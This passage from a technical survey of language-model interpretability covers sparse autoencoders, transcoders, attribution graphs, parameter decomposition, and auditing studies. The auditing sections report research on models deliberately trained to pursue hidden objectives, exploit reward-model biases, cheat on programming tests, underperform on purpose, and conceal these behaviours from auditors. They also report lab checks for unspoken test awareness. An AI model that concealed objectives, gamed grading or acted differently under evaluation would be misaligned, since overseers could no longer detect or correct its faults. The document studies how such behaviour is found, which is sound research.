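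*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) reports more reassuring results. The features that recur between runs contribute most to reconstructing the activations and preserving the model's predictions. The others have little effect individually, and many respond to rare surface patterns in the text. In a simulation with known features, different runs found the same low-dimensional spaces but chose different directions within them, much as two people could draw different axes on the same tabletop. An auditor could therefore put more trust in a claim that something lies in such a space than in the name given to any single direction.

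### Transcoders and replacement models

An SAE describes a vector at one point in the network but not how the network computed it. A transcoder uses the same kind of dictionary to approximate the computation. It takes an MLP's input and predicts the MLP's output as a sum of a few learned directions.

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, use a cross-layer version, in which a feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs at that layer and every later one. If xk is the stream at layer k, the activations and the output at layer l are

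ak = JumpReLU(Ek xk)

yl = D1→l a1 + D2→l a2 + … + Dl→l al + el

Here E and D are tables of learned weights, and JumpReLU sets any value below a threshold to zero. The error el is whatever the features fail to reproduce. Letting a feature write to many layers shortens the explanation. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the explanation from a version with a separate transcoder for each layer included a chain of seven steps consisting only of Copenhagen features. The cross-layer version collapsed this chain into features at the first layer. But if the original model builds up "Copenhagen" layer by layer, the shorter explanation is wrong about the mechanism.

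Removing the errors and running the features in place of all the MLPs gives a replacement model. Ameisen and colleagues built one for an 18-layer language model and trained a similar transcoder on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku:

| Original model | Features in all | Active per token | Reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18-layer model | 10 million | 88 | 11.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 30 million | 235 | 21.7% |

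The 18-layer replacement chose the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. The test left out tokens that the original got wrong or predicted with more than 80% confidence, so agreement on ordinary text would probably be higher. The match is still much looser than that of the EBM's graphs, which reproduce its score for every case. Errors of around a tenth also accumulate, because each layer receives a stream already distorted by the earlier replacements.

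### Attribution graphs

To study a single prompt, Ameisen and colleagues run the original model, record the replacement model's error at every layer and position, and add these errors back to the replacement as fixed numbers. They also freeze the attention patterns, which determine how much each position draws on the others, and the scaling factors used in normalization. The resulting model's output on that prompt exactly matches the original's.

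With these pieces frozen, the total input to a feature t, before its threshold, is a plain sum:

input to t = Σ as · ws→t, summed over all earlier features, tokens and errors s

Each term is an arrow in an attribution graph, which runs from the words of the prompt to the predicted token. Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows, so a program removes those with little influence. The smaller graph typically has a tenth as many nodes and explains 20% less of the model's behavior. Hundreds of nodes may still remain, and a researcher then groups similar features by hand.

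The graph for "36+59=" in Claude 3.5 Haiku has parallel paths. One combines the final digits, 6 and 9, and favors answers ending in 5. Others estimate the sum, with features for totals near 92. Together, the paths lead to 95. Some features act as a lookup table, for example by responding when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9.

The lookup features are needed for the same reason that an additive model can't represent an interaction. Suppose a feature's input is the sum of separate contributions from two numbers. Its input for 1+4 plus its input for 2+3 then equals its input for 1+3 plus its input for 2+4, because both totals contain the same four contributions. If the feature is active for 1+4 and 2+3, it must also be active for 1+3 or 2+4, so it can't detect a sum of 5 in one step.

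Ameisen and colleagues checked the graph by reversing features in the original model. When they reversed the feature for "ends in 6", the model answered 98, which has the right size and the final digit of 9+9. That fits the graph. But when they reversed "ends in 9", the model answered 91, while the same logic predicts 92. Across many features, the graph's estimate of how strongly one feature influences another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect. Predictions were reasonably good one layer after a change and much worse many layers later.

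An attribution graph therefore resembles an additive model only for a single prompt. An additive credit model has inputs with known meanings and applies the same curves to every applicant. In an attribution graph, the units are learned in training and people name them afterwards. The sum is exact for one prompt because error terms cover whatever the units miss, but the attention patterns, error terms and active features all change from prompt to prompt.

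Naming the units is difficult. Haiku completed twelve prompts with the word "during", but no feature was active on all twelve, because the dictionary had split "say 'during'" into several narrower features. In the arithmetic study, the researchers could plot every feature over all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100, a complete check that few concepts outside arithmetic allow. The plots showed that they had mislabeled some features from ordinary text examples. For instance, they had taken a feature for "6 plus 9" to mean "the sum ends in 5".

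The errors can also hide the whole explanation. When a user asked for malware in scrambled spelling and the model refused, almost every node on the scrambled words was an error, so nobody could trace what had triggered the refusal. Freezing attention also hides some steps. When asked when the Second World War ended, with 1945 as option B, the model answered B. The graph traced the answer to a feature for the correct option but could not show how the model had recognized 1945 as correct, because that step happened in the attention patterns. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) gave outsiders software to make these graphs for open-weight models, and describes the graphs as only partially revealing a model's steps.

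### Splitting the weights

Transcoders replace the MLPs with something else. Parameter decomposition keeps the original network and splits its weights into a sum. Dan Braun and colleagues proposed the first version, Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition, in 2025. It was expensive, because every part could be as large as the whole network. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) made the parts much smaller by writing each weight matrix W as

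W = u1v1ᵀ + u2v2ᵀ + … + uCvCᵀ + Δ

Each term measures how far the incoming vector extends along v and adds that multiple of u to the output. The remainder Δ makes the sum exact, and training keeps it small. The sum can have more terms than the matrix has rows or columns, so it can represent features in superposition. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) extended the method to transformers, and Bushnaq and colleagues then applied a stricter version to a complete four-layer language model with 67 million parameters.

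An exact sum is again easy to get. One could invent a separate component for each training example that produces the right output for that example, then put whatever is left into one more component. The components would add up to the original weights, and using the right one for each example would reproduce the model's behavior, but the result would be a lookup table unrelated to how the network works.

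Bushnaq and colleagues rule this out by requiring that, for each input, any combination of the unneeded components can be removed, wholly or partly, without changing the output. Suppose one component adds 5 to a token's score and another subtracts 5. Removing both changes nothing, so a test that only removed all the unneeded components at once could wrongly treat both as unneeded. Removing just one shifts the score by 5, so under the stricter test both are needed. There are too many combinations to try them all, so training uses random ones and ones that an adversarial search picks to change the output as much as possible.

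They ended up with about 10,000 components in use, of which an average of 205 mattered at any one position. The table shows how well the model predicts new text when it runs on the components without Δ. Its last column gives the share of the original training compute that would produce an equally good model:

| Components in use | Loss | Equivalent training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
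| All | 2.72 | 82% |
| Needed ones, plus random fractions of the rest | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only those with some importance for the input | 2.94 | 12% |

The parts add up almost perfectly, but the short explanation, with about 205 parts, loses a good deal. The strict test also fails if the adversary searches long enough. After 20 steps of searching for a harmful combination, the KL divergence (a standard measure of difference) between the output and the original was 0.83, and after 320 steps it was 40. Certain combinations of components marked as unneeded can therefore still badly distort the output. Bushnaq and colleagues think complete robustness may be too much to ask, but they do not know how much is enough.

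Their comparison with transcoders exposes a weakness of replacement models. They trained transcoders to preserve the final output while each one received the original model's stream. With that input, the best of them raised the loss by only 0.18, but when each transcoder instead received the stream that the other replacements had produced, the loss rose by 2.9 to 3.5. Transcoders trained on the distorted stream failed when given the original one, because they had learned to compensate for one another's errors, which the original MLPs do not do. The parameter components raised the loss by 0.32 to 0.42 in every setting, so they were less accurate than the best transcoders but did not depend on one pattern of errors.

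The method also applies to attention, which attribution graphs hold fixed. The attention score between two positions is a sum over pairs of components, one reading the current position and the other an earlier one, much like an additive model with only pair terms. In the second attention layer, one pair was responsible for much of the attention to the previous few tokens across several attention heads. Removing one member of the pair sharply reduced attention to recent tokens, while removing other components of the same kind hardly changed it.

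Uniqueness is less impressive. Bushnaq and colleagues trained each method from five random starts and, for every part found in one run, measured its cosine similarity to the closest part in another:

| Parts compared | Average similarity |
|---|---|
| Transcoder for each layer, usual training | 0.81 |
| Cross-layer transcoder, usual training | 0.61 |
| Transcoder for each layer, trained on the final output | 0.44 |
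| Cross-layer transcoder, trained on the final output | 0.35 |
| Parameter components, reading direction v | 0.52 |
| Parameter components, writing direction u | 0.48 |
| Parameter components, whole | 0.28 |

The score for whole components is low partly because it multiplies the similarities of u and v. Untrained components score about 0.01, so the runs do agree to some extent. The transcoders here had only about 4,000 features, and the SAE results suggest that larger ones would agree less. Parameter decomposition does avoid splitting features. When given eight times as many components, it still used only 6,500 to 7,000, while the transcoders used nearly every feature they were given.

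Bushnaq and colleagues doubt that a single correct decomposition exists, and suggest that a network may have a range of equally faithful ones. When they announced *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, they called the approach more or less ready for models that people care about. That looks optimistic, given the weak robustness and the small size of the test model.

### Networks trained with few connections

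In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues instead simplified the network during training. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero. In their sparsest models, about 1 weight in 1,000 was nonzero. Each neuron then has few connections, which makes the network less likely to spread a concept over many neurons.

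They trained these models on Python code and chose 20 simple tasks, such as closing a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit, meaning the fewest neurons and channels that could still do the task with everything else frozen at its average value. These circuits had about one-sixteenth as many connections as those in ordinary models with the same overall accuracy.

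The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 connections, and a reader can follow every weight involved. One neuron in an early layer is active on either kind of mark, and another is positive on double marks and negative on single ones. At the end of the string, an attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal from it. The copied signal determines the answer.

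Another circuit determines whether to close a list with one bracket or two. It averages an "open bracket" signal over all the preceding text and checks whether the result is high enough. Gao and colleagues predicted that this would fail on long lists, because the average for two open brackets falls from 0.2 over ten tokens to 0.02 over 100. The full model made this mistake, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. Using a circuit to predict an unknown fault is better evidence of understanding it than giving it a plausible label.

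The weights a person reads in the sparse model are the ones it runs on, but a circuit only approximates that model and covers one task. Deleting the circuit's nodes and leaving the rest intact badly damaged performance. This rules out a separate backup circuit that could do the task alone, but there could still be alternatives that share some of the same nodes. The components in the quotation circuit have 41 connections in all, of which the task uses 9, so the model may also use them for other tasks.

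*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) finds that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse models can be explained individually, a far larger share than in ordinary models. But sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of the same ability, and Gao and colleagues do not expect them to match the most capable models. In more complex tasks, concepts are still spread over several nodes.

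To explain existing models, Gao and colleagues also trained a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with learned maps called bridges that translate activations between the two at each layer. When they changed the sparse model's channel for the kind of mark and translated the change back, the ordinary model became much more likely to output the other mark. The effect was weaker in a second test, on whether a line of code should end in a colon. Using bridges reintroduces the approximation that sparse training had avoided, because the sparse model again stands in for the model being explained.

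### Several circuits for one behavior

A fixed additive model without pair terms has unique curves once they are centered. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) show in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* that circuits are not guaranteed to be unique, even when the researcher knows every weight and can test every input. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three units each to compute the parity of two bits, then tried every possible circuit inside it and found 85 that gave the right answer for all inputs when run alone.

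Each circuit also had many readings. Suppose a unit's activation is 0 when both bits are 0, 1 when only one of them is 1, and 2 when both are. The unit computes OR if any activation above 0.5 counts as "on", but AND if the cutoff is 1.5. Méloux and colleagues kept only readings in which every unit's role followed consistently from the units before it, and still found an average of 536 per circuit, or about 45,500 in all.

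Starting from an algorithm did not help. Researchers wrote down two ways to compute parity from simpler logical steps, then looked for units in the network that matched those steps. A match counted only if changing the units always had the same effect as the corresponding change to the algorithm. Both algorithms passed this causal test, and together they fitted the network in 159 ways.

As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of circuit explanations rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. Training a network to compute several logical functions at once reduced the number, presumably because the network had less spare capacity. Part of a larger network that told handwritten zeros from ones had 3,209 valid circuits. Choosing the simplest circuit did not narrow the explanations to one either.

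These are toy networks, and Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that language models may behave differently. They also point out that an explanation doesn't have to be the only one to be useful, if it predicts what the model will do or lets someone control it. The bracket circuit passed that kind of test.

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) finds a related problem in language models, which takes a different form depending on the size of a circuit's units. When circuits are built from whole attention heads and MLP layers, most of the same units recur across examples of a task. But these circuits also overlap heavily between tasks, because they consist largely of the same MLP layers, so they reveal little about any particular task. Circuits built from single neurons are specific to their task, but the neurons change from example to example.

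## What internal decompositions add to audits of language models

A decomposition of a language model may be useful to auditors even if it is incomplete or not unique, as long as it helps them find a fault they would otherwise miss. Researchers can test this by planting a fault in a model and measuring how often people or programs find it with and without access to its internals.

### A hidden objective

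Samuel Marks and colleagues ran the best-known test of this kind in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a language model on invented documents about 52 biases of reward models, the programs that grade a model's answers during training. They then trained it to exploit some of these biases and to conceal its objective. The model also exploited biases described only in the documents, which suggests it had learned a general objective of getting high grades.

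Four teams that knew nothing about this training then searched the model for anything worrying. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data found the objective, while the fourth, which could only converse with the model, did not. The successful teams used SAEs, behavioral tests and searches of the training data. How much the SAEs contributed is unclear, because every team that could look inside the model could also read the data. Marks later wrote that semantic search, which finds text by meaning instead of exact wording, was a good baseline in this game, and that training data was easier to understand without interpretability tools than Marks had realized.

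### Fifty-six models with planted behaviors

Games with human auditors are hard to repeat because a team that has learned the answer cannot play again. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) replaced the teams with an AI agent and the single model with 56. Each is a version of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B with one of 14 planted behaviors, such as a slight preference for Russia's geopolitical interests or a habit of cheating on programming tests. They planted each behavior in some models by training on conversations that display it, and in others by training on invented documents that describe it. They also trained every model not to confess, using only examples of evasive answers for half the models and adding confessions marked as bad for the other half.

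The agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, could always chat with the model. In each set of runs it had at most one further tool. It finished with ten guesses, and a run succeeded if any of them described the planted behavior. The table shows some of the results:

| Extra tool | Looks inside the model? | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | 35.5% |
| The model continues many varied pieces of raw text | No | 58.0% |
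| The model writes the user's next message in many varied chats | No | 53.2% |
| The model answers many prompts with forced opening words | No | 51.6% |
| Adding an "honesty" direction to the model's activations | Yes | 22.3% |

In the three best tools, a second AI model wrote the varied prompts. When the agent had to write the prompts itself, the same techniques did no better than ordinary chat.

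The five tools for examining model internals helped most on models that had learned their behavior from documents and had the weaker training against confession, raising the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with the stronger training, the tools lowered the rate by about 4 percentage points. SAEs gave little benefit on any of the four types of model.

SAEs did help with some individual behaviors. For one of the models that were unusually skeptical of laws regulating AI, the agent found the bias in 1 of 16 runs by chatting with the model and in 8 of 16 with an SAE, whose active features concerned AI governance and criticism of government. But it succeeded in 15 of 16 runs with either of two tools that did not use the model's internals, and in 14 with an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations.

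Sheshadri and colleagues also found that a tool can produce the right evidence without improving the audit. In a model that cheated on programming tests, the SAE showed features for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. The agent still asked general questions about puzzles and code, and never tried a problem that would have revealed the cheating. The honesty direction made audits worse because it led models to admit to faults they did not have, and the agent then pursued these false leads. A more capable agent than Haiku 4.5 might use the same evidence better.

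The hardest models were trained on conversations and had the stronger training against confession. The agent succeeded with them only 22.2% of the time across all tools, and no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points. The benchmark does not measure false alarms, because every model has a planted behavior and every run ends with ten guesses.

Questioning a model is not always enough either. Sheshadri and colleagues cite a 2025 game by Jordan Taylor and colleagues in which auditors without access to the models' internals could not identify models that deliberately underperformed on tests.

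### Planted rules over named inputs

A tool that examines a model's internals can seem useful when it only recovers information that prompting the model would have produced. *Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed et al., 2026) controls for this by training models to give true explanations of their decisions, false ones or none. Its 720 models are versions of Google's small Gemma 2 2B. Each makes yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, from ten named fields. The hidden rule for these decisions is a decision tree that uses one to four of the fields.

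An auditor, also a language model, saw ten of the model's decisions and wrote down a rule, which another language model applied to new cases. The table shows how often the resulting predictions were right:

| What the auditor had besides the ten decisions | No explanation | True explanation | False explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| The model's explanation | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
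| Relevance patching | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
| SAE features | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3% | 70.7% | 75.5% |

Relevance patching traces credit for a decision back through the network to the input fields. Simple gradients also helped; they measure how much a small change to each field's representation would affect the decision. To see why SAEs did not help, Zhong and colleagues examined the scores each method gave the fields. Whether a field belonged to the hidden rule explained 56% of the variation in the relevance scores but at most about 2% in the SAE scores. The SAE features mostly described the case the model was deciding, but an auditor needed to know which parts of the case affected the decision.

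Zhong and colleagues also prove a limit on what any tool can add. Let I be the information that the tool's output carries about the model's decision on a new case, beyond what the auditor already knows from the ten decisions, the explanation and the case itself. The best achievable accuracy then rises by at most

√(I / 2)

with I measured in nats, a unit equal to about 1.44 bits. A tool that adds 0.02 nats can therefore raise accuracy by at most 10 percentage points, and one that only repeats the model's explanation adds nothing.

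One method in the study searched for small decision trees that fitted the ten decisions and took a majority vote among them, without using a language model or any internals. It was right 77.1% of the time for models without explanations and 78.5% for models with false explanations, about as often as the gradient methods. However, it had the advantage of assuming the correct form of rule, which an auditor of an ordinary language model could not do.

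### Behavior that nobody planted

Planted faults may be easier to find than natural ones because the training that plants them leaves traces. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, therefore looked for odd behavior in models' answers to real users' prompts. An AI agent then edited the prompts to find the cause. In one case, a line of code produced random numbers between 2 and 11, but Gemma 3 27B gave the range as 2 to 9 in 26 of 30 answers. After the agent renamed the code's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the model made the mistake in only 1 of 30.

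Karvonen and colleagues then gave Claude Opus 4.8 the original conversation and a proposed edit, and asked it how likely the edit was to change the behavior. SAEs did not improve its predictions for either of the two models studied. Neither did activation oracles or natural-language autoencoders, which turn an activation into a written description. The result held when GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro made the predictions instead.

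The tools usually picked up both the edited part of the prompt and the behavior, but hardly ever the connection between them. The written descriptions stated a cause in only 0.6% of the cases where an edit changed the behavior. When a model has a planted secret, an auditor can look for a concept that is active in the network but absent from the prompt. A natural fault often depends on something that is in the prompt, so its activity in the network doesn't stand out.

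The predictor could read activations but not change them, because changing them would have nearly meant running the experiment it was supposed to predict. The result therefore does not count against methods that intervene in the network. Karvonen and colleagues also considered whether interpretability tools are better at suggesting explanations than at choosing between them. They examined four published cases in which a natural-language autoencoder had suggested the cause of a strange behavior, and found that Claude Opus could guess each cause from a description of the behavior alone.

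Even when researchers plant the faults deliberately, audit results depend on how they trained the model. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) gave versions of Llama 3.1 8B one of three medical biases: diagnosing rheumatoid arthritis in women, recommending aggressive treatment for young patients, or choosing low doses for Asian patients. An AI auditor saw ten biased answers and could then question the model. SAE features, honesty steering and a tool that translates activations into likely words all helped the auditor find the racial bias, but honesty steering made it worse at finding the age bias. Without these tools, the auditor did best on models whose written reasoning mentioned the bias.

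Among the models with the racial bias, the word-translation tool revealed more about those that had kept more of their medical knowledge. But it revealed less about the models with the gender bias when they had remained better at ordinary conversation. This makes it hard to predict from one set of test models how well a tool will work on another.

### Probes against sparse autoencoders

Many safety tasks only require detecting a known problem, such as a user asking for help with something harmful. The usual tool is a linear probe, which computes

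w·x + b

from an activation vector x. This is an additive model with straight lines for curves, and its inputs are the numbers inside the network. People fit the weights w to labeled examples, here harmful and harmless prompts, whereas an SAE learns its directions without labels.

In 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared linear probes with detectors built from a few SAE features on Gemma 2 9B. They expected the SAE detectors to do better on unfamiliar prompts, because a few meaningful features should pick up fewer accidental patterns. They trained on about 4,000 prompts and tested on 3,850 from other sources, some of which used new tricks to get around a model's refusals. The linear probe had an AUC of about 0.999 on the new prompts, and the best single SAE feature did worse. Detectors with five or more features came close to the linear probe on familiar kinds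 of prompt but lost more accuracy than it did on the new ones.

The SAE's reconstruction error is part of the reason. A linear probe on the original vector can use information in that error, but a detector built from SAE features cannot. When the researchers trained a linear probe on the reconstructed vectors instead, its score fell by 0.002 on familiar prompts and 0.048 on new ones.

The SAE was useful for checking the data. One of the best features for telling harmful prompts from harmless ones responded to question marks, because only the harmless examples contained questions. The researchers removed this and other accidental differences before the comparison. The linear probe benefited from the correction too, so the comparison somewhat understates the value of the SAE. But *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) found that simple methods could detect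 such problems about as well. The DeepMind team decided to make basic SAE research a lower priority for the time being.

Marks objected that even a perfect SAE might not produce better detectors, so the experiment did not test whether SAEs find the right concepts. Marks argued that interpretability is most valuable when people lack the labeled data to separate a good mechanism from a bad one. For example, a program that infers people's occupations from their biographies may rely on gender. Marks and colleagues had used SAEs to remove that influence without examples labeled by gender. Marks conceded that deleting gendered words also works well on this task, which makes the SAE result a weaker demonstration than it first seemed.

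Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) later tested more directly whether SAEs find the right concepts. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, they built artificial data from known features and found that SAEs recovered only 9% of them.

### Internal evidence in the assessments of 2026

Laboratories have mainly applied these tools to questions whose answers nobody knows. Karvonen and colleagues give examples from the system cards, or safety reports, that Anthropic published for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic looked inside the models for signs that they recognized a test without mentioning it, or were reasoning about how their answers would be graded. It reported most of these findings with caveats about how far to trust the tools.

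*White-Box Interpretability*, a third party's summary of the system card for the earlier Claude Mythos Preview, reports that Anthropic trained an SAE on a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model and used gradients to pick out the features that affected its behavior. The feature labels included "strategic manipulation" and "avoiding suspicion". Yalvaçer, in *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card*, reports that Anthropic also suppressed the internal signs that the model recognized a test, to see whether it would then behave differently. Suppressing these signs provides better evidence than a label because it tests whether they affect behavior. If the behavior stays the same, however, the intervention may have missed part of what the model represents.

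Outside assessors have relied on other kinds of internal information. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, AI companies gave METR, a nonprofit evaluator, access to their most capable internal models. METR could read the models' raw chains of thought (the text they write while working on a problem) and received confidential information about how the companies used and monitored the models. Chains of thought are easier to read than SAE features, but Karvonen and colleagues found natural cases in which the chain of thought did not reflect the real cause of an answer.

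In November 2026 OpenAI announced that Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire would work inside the company as assessors (*Our first phase of embedded assessments*). Goodfire has released SAEs for open models. Six people from Apollo Research are to spend four months examining whether models try to undermine their own alignment or the controls on them. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) lists four areas of work, including whether anyone could detect reasoning about such attempts. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well OpenAI's own tests capture deception and similar behavior. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised outside researchers access like that of employees, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the pilot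 appears much more restrictive.

### How these audits differ from audits of additive models

The audits of language models resemble the audit of the pneumonia model in aim more than in what the auditor could inspect:

| | Pneumonia model | AuditBench | Laboratories' assessments |
|---|---|---|---|
| What auditors looked for | Any implausible curve | Any hidden behavior | Specific concerns, such as unspoken awareness of a test |
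| Was the truth known? | Partly, from medical knowledge | Yes | Usually not |
| How could a fault escape notice? | A reader overlooks or misjudges a graph | The conversations and tools never bring it up | The same, and nobody can count the misses |
| Could auditors repair it? | Yes, by editing a curve | Not tested | Possibly, by changing instructions or retraining |

The doctors could overlook a dangerous curve, but it was in the set of graphs, so a more careful reader could find it later. An auditor of a language model has no such finite set to check. Reading every feature label in an SAE will not reveal a fault if the SAE has no feature for it or if the fault lies in the SAE's reconstruction error.

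Repairs also differ, because the doctors could calculate beforehand how an edit would affect every prediction. The system card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 reports that Anthropic dealt with some child-safety problems largely by changing the standing instructions on its website, and was working on them in training for later models. New instructions can fix a behavior, but developers have to test the model further to find out what else the instructions change.

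No study appears to have tested additive models and internal decompositions of language models on the same auditing task. *Pando* comes close, because it compared SAEs with a search for simple rules on models that make decisions from named fields. But those rules were decision trees, and *Pando* did not fit an additive model to the decisions.

In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, Liu and Yang (2026) trained eight models, including two EBMs, on records of stroke patients. They then made 24 copies, each with one planted flaw, such as a reversed effect of age. GPT-6 Astra audited every model by querying it, without seeing any curves. It also wrote an approximation of each model as a sum of straight lines, bent lines and products of two inputs. These approximations explained an average of 97.6% of the variation in the models' scores, but typically had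 128 terms, too many for a doctor to read at a glance.

GPT-6 Astra found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs, and listed it first in 68 of them. It missed only the smallest reversed effect, in all three runs on that model. However, its instructions listed the three kinds of flaw, and a script written to find them found all 24 planted flaws. GPT-6 Astra also reported many minor problems, especially in EBMs, whose curves are full of small steps. It listed at least one problem in 21 of 24 runs on models without a planted flaw. Of all the reported problems that could be checked, Liu and Yang could not find 15% in the model. For two neural networks, they repeated the audit with access to the weights as well as queries. The approximations then explained 95.1% of the variation, compared with 94.7% from queries alone.
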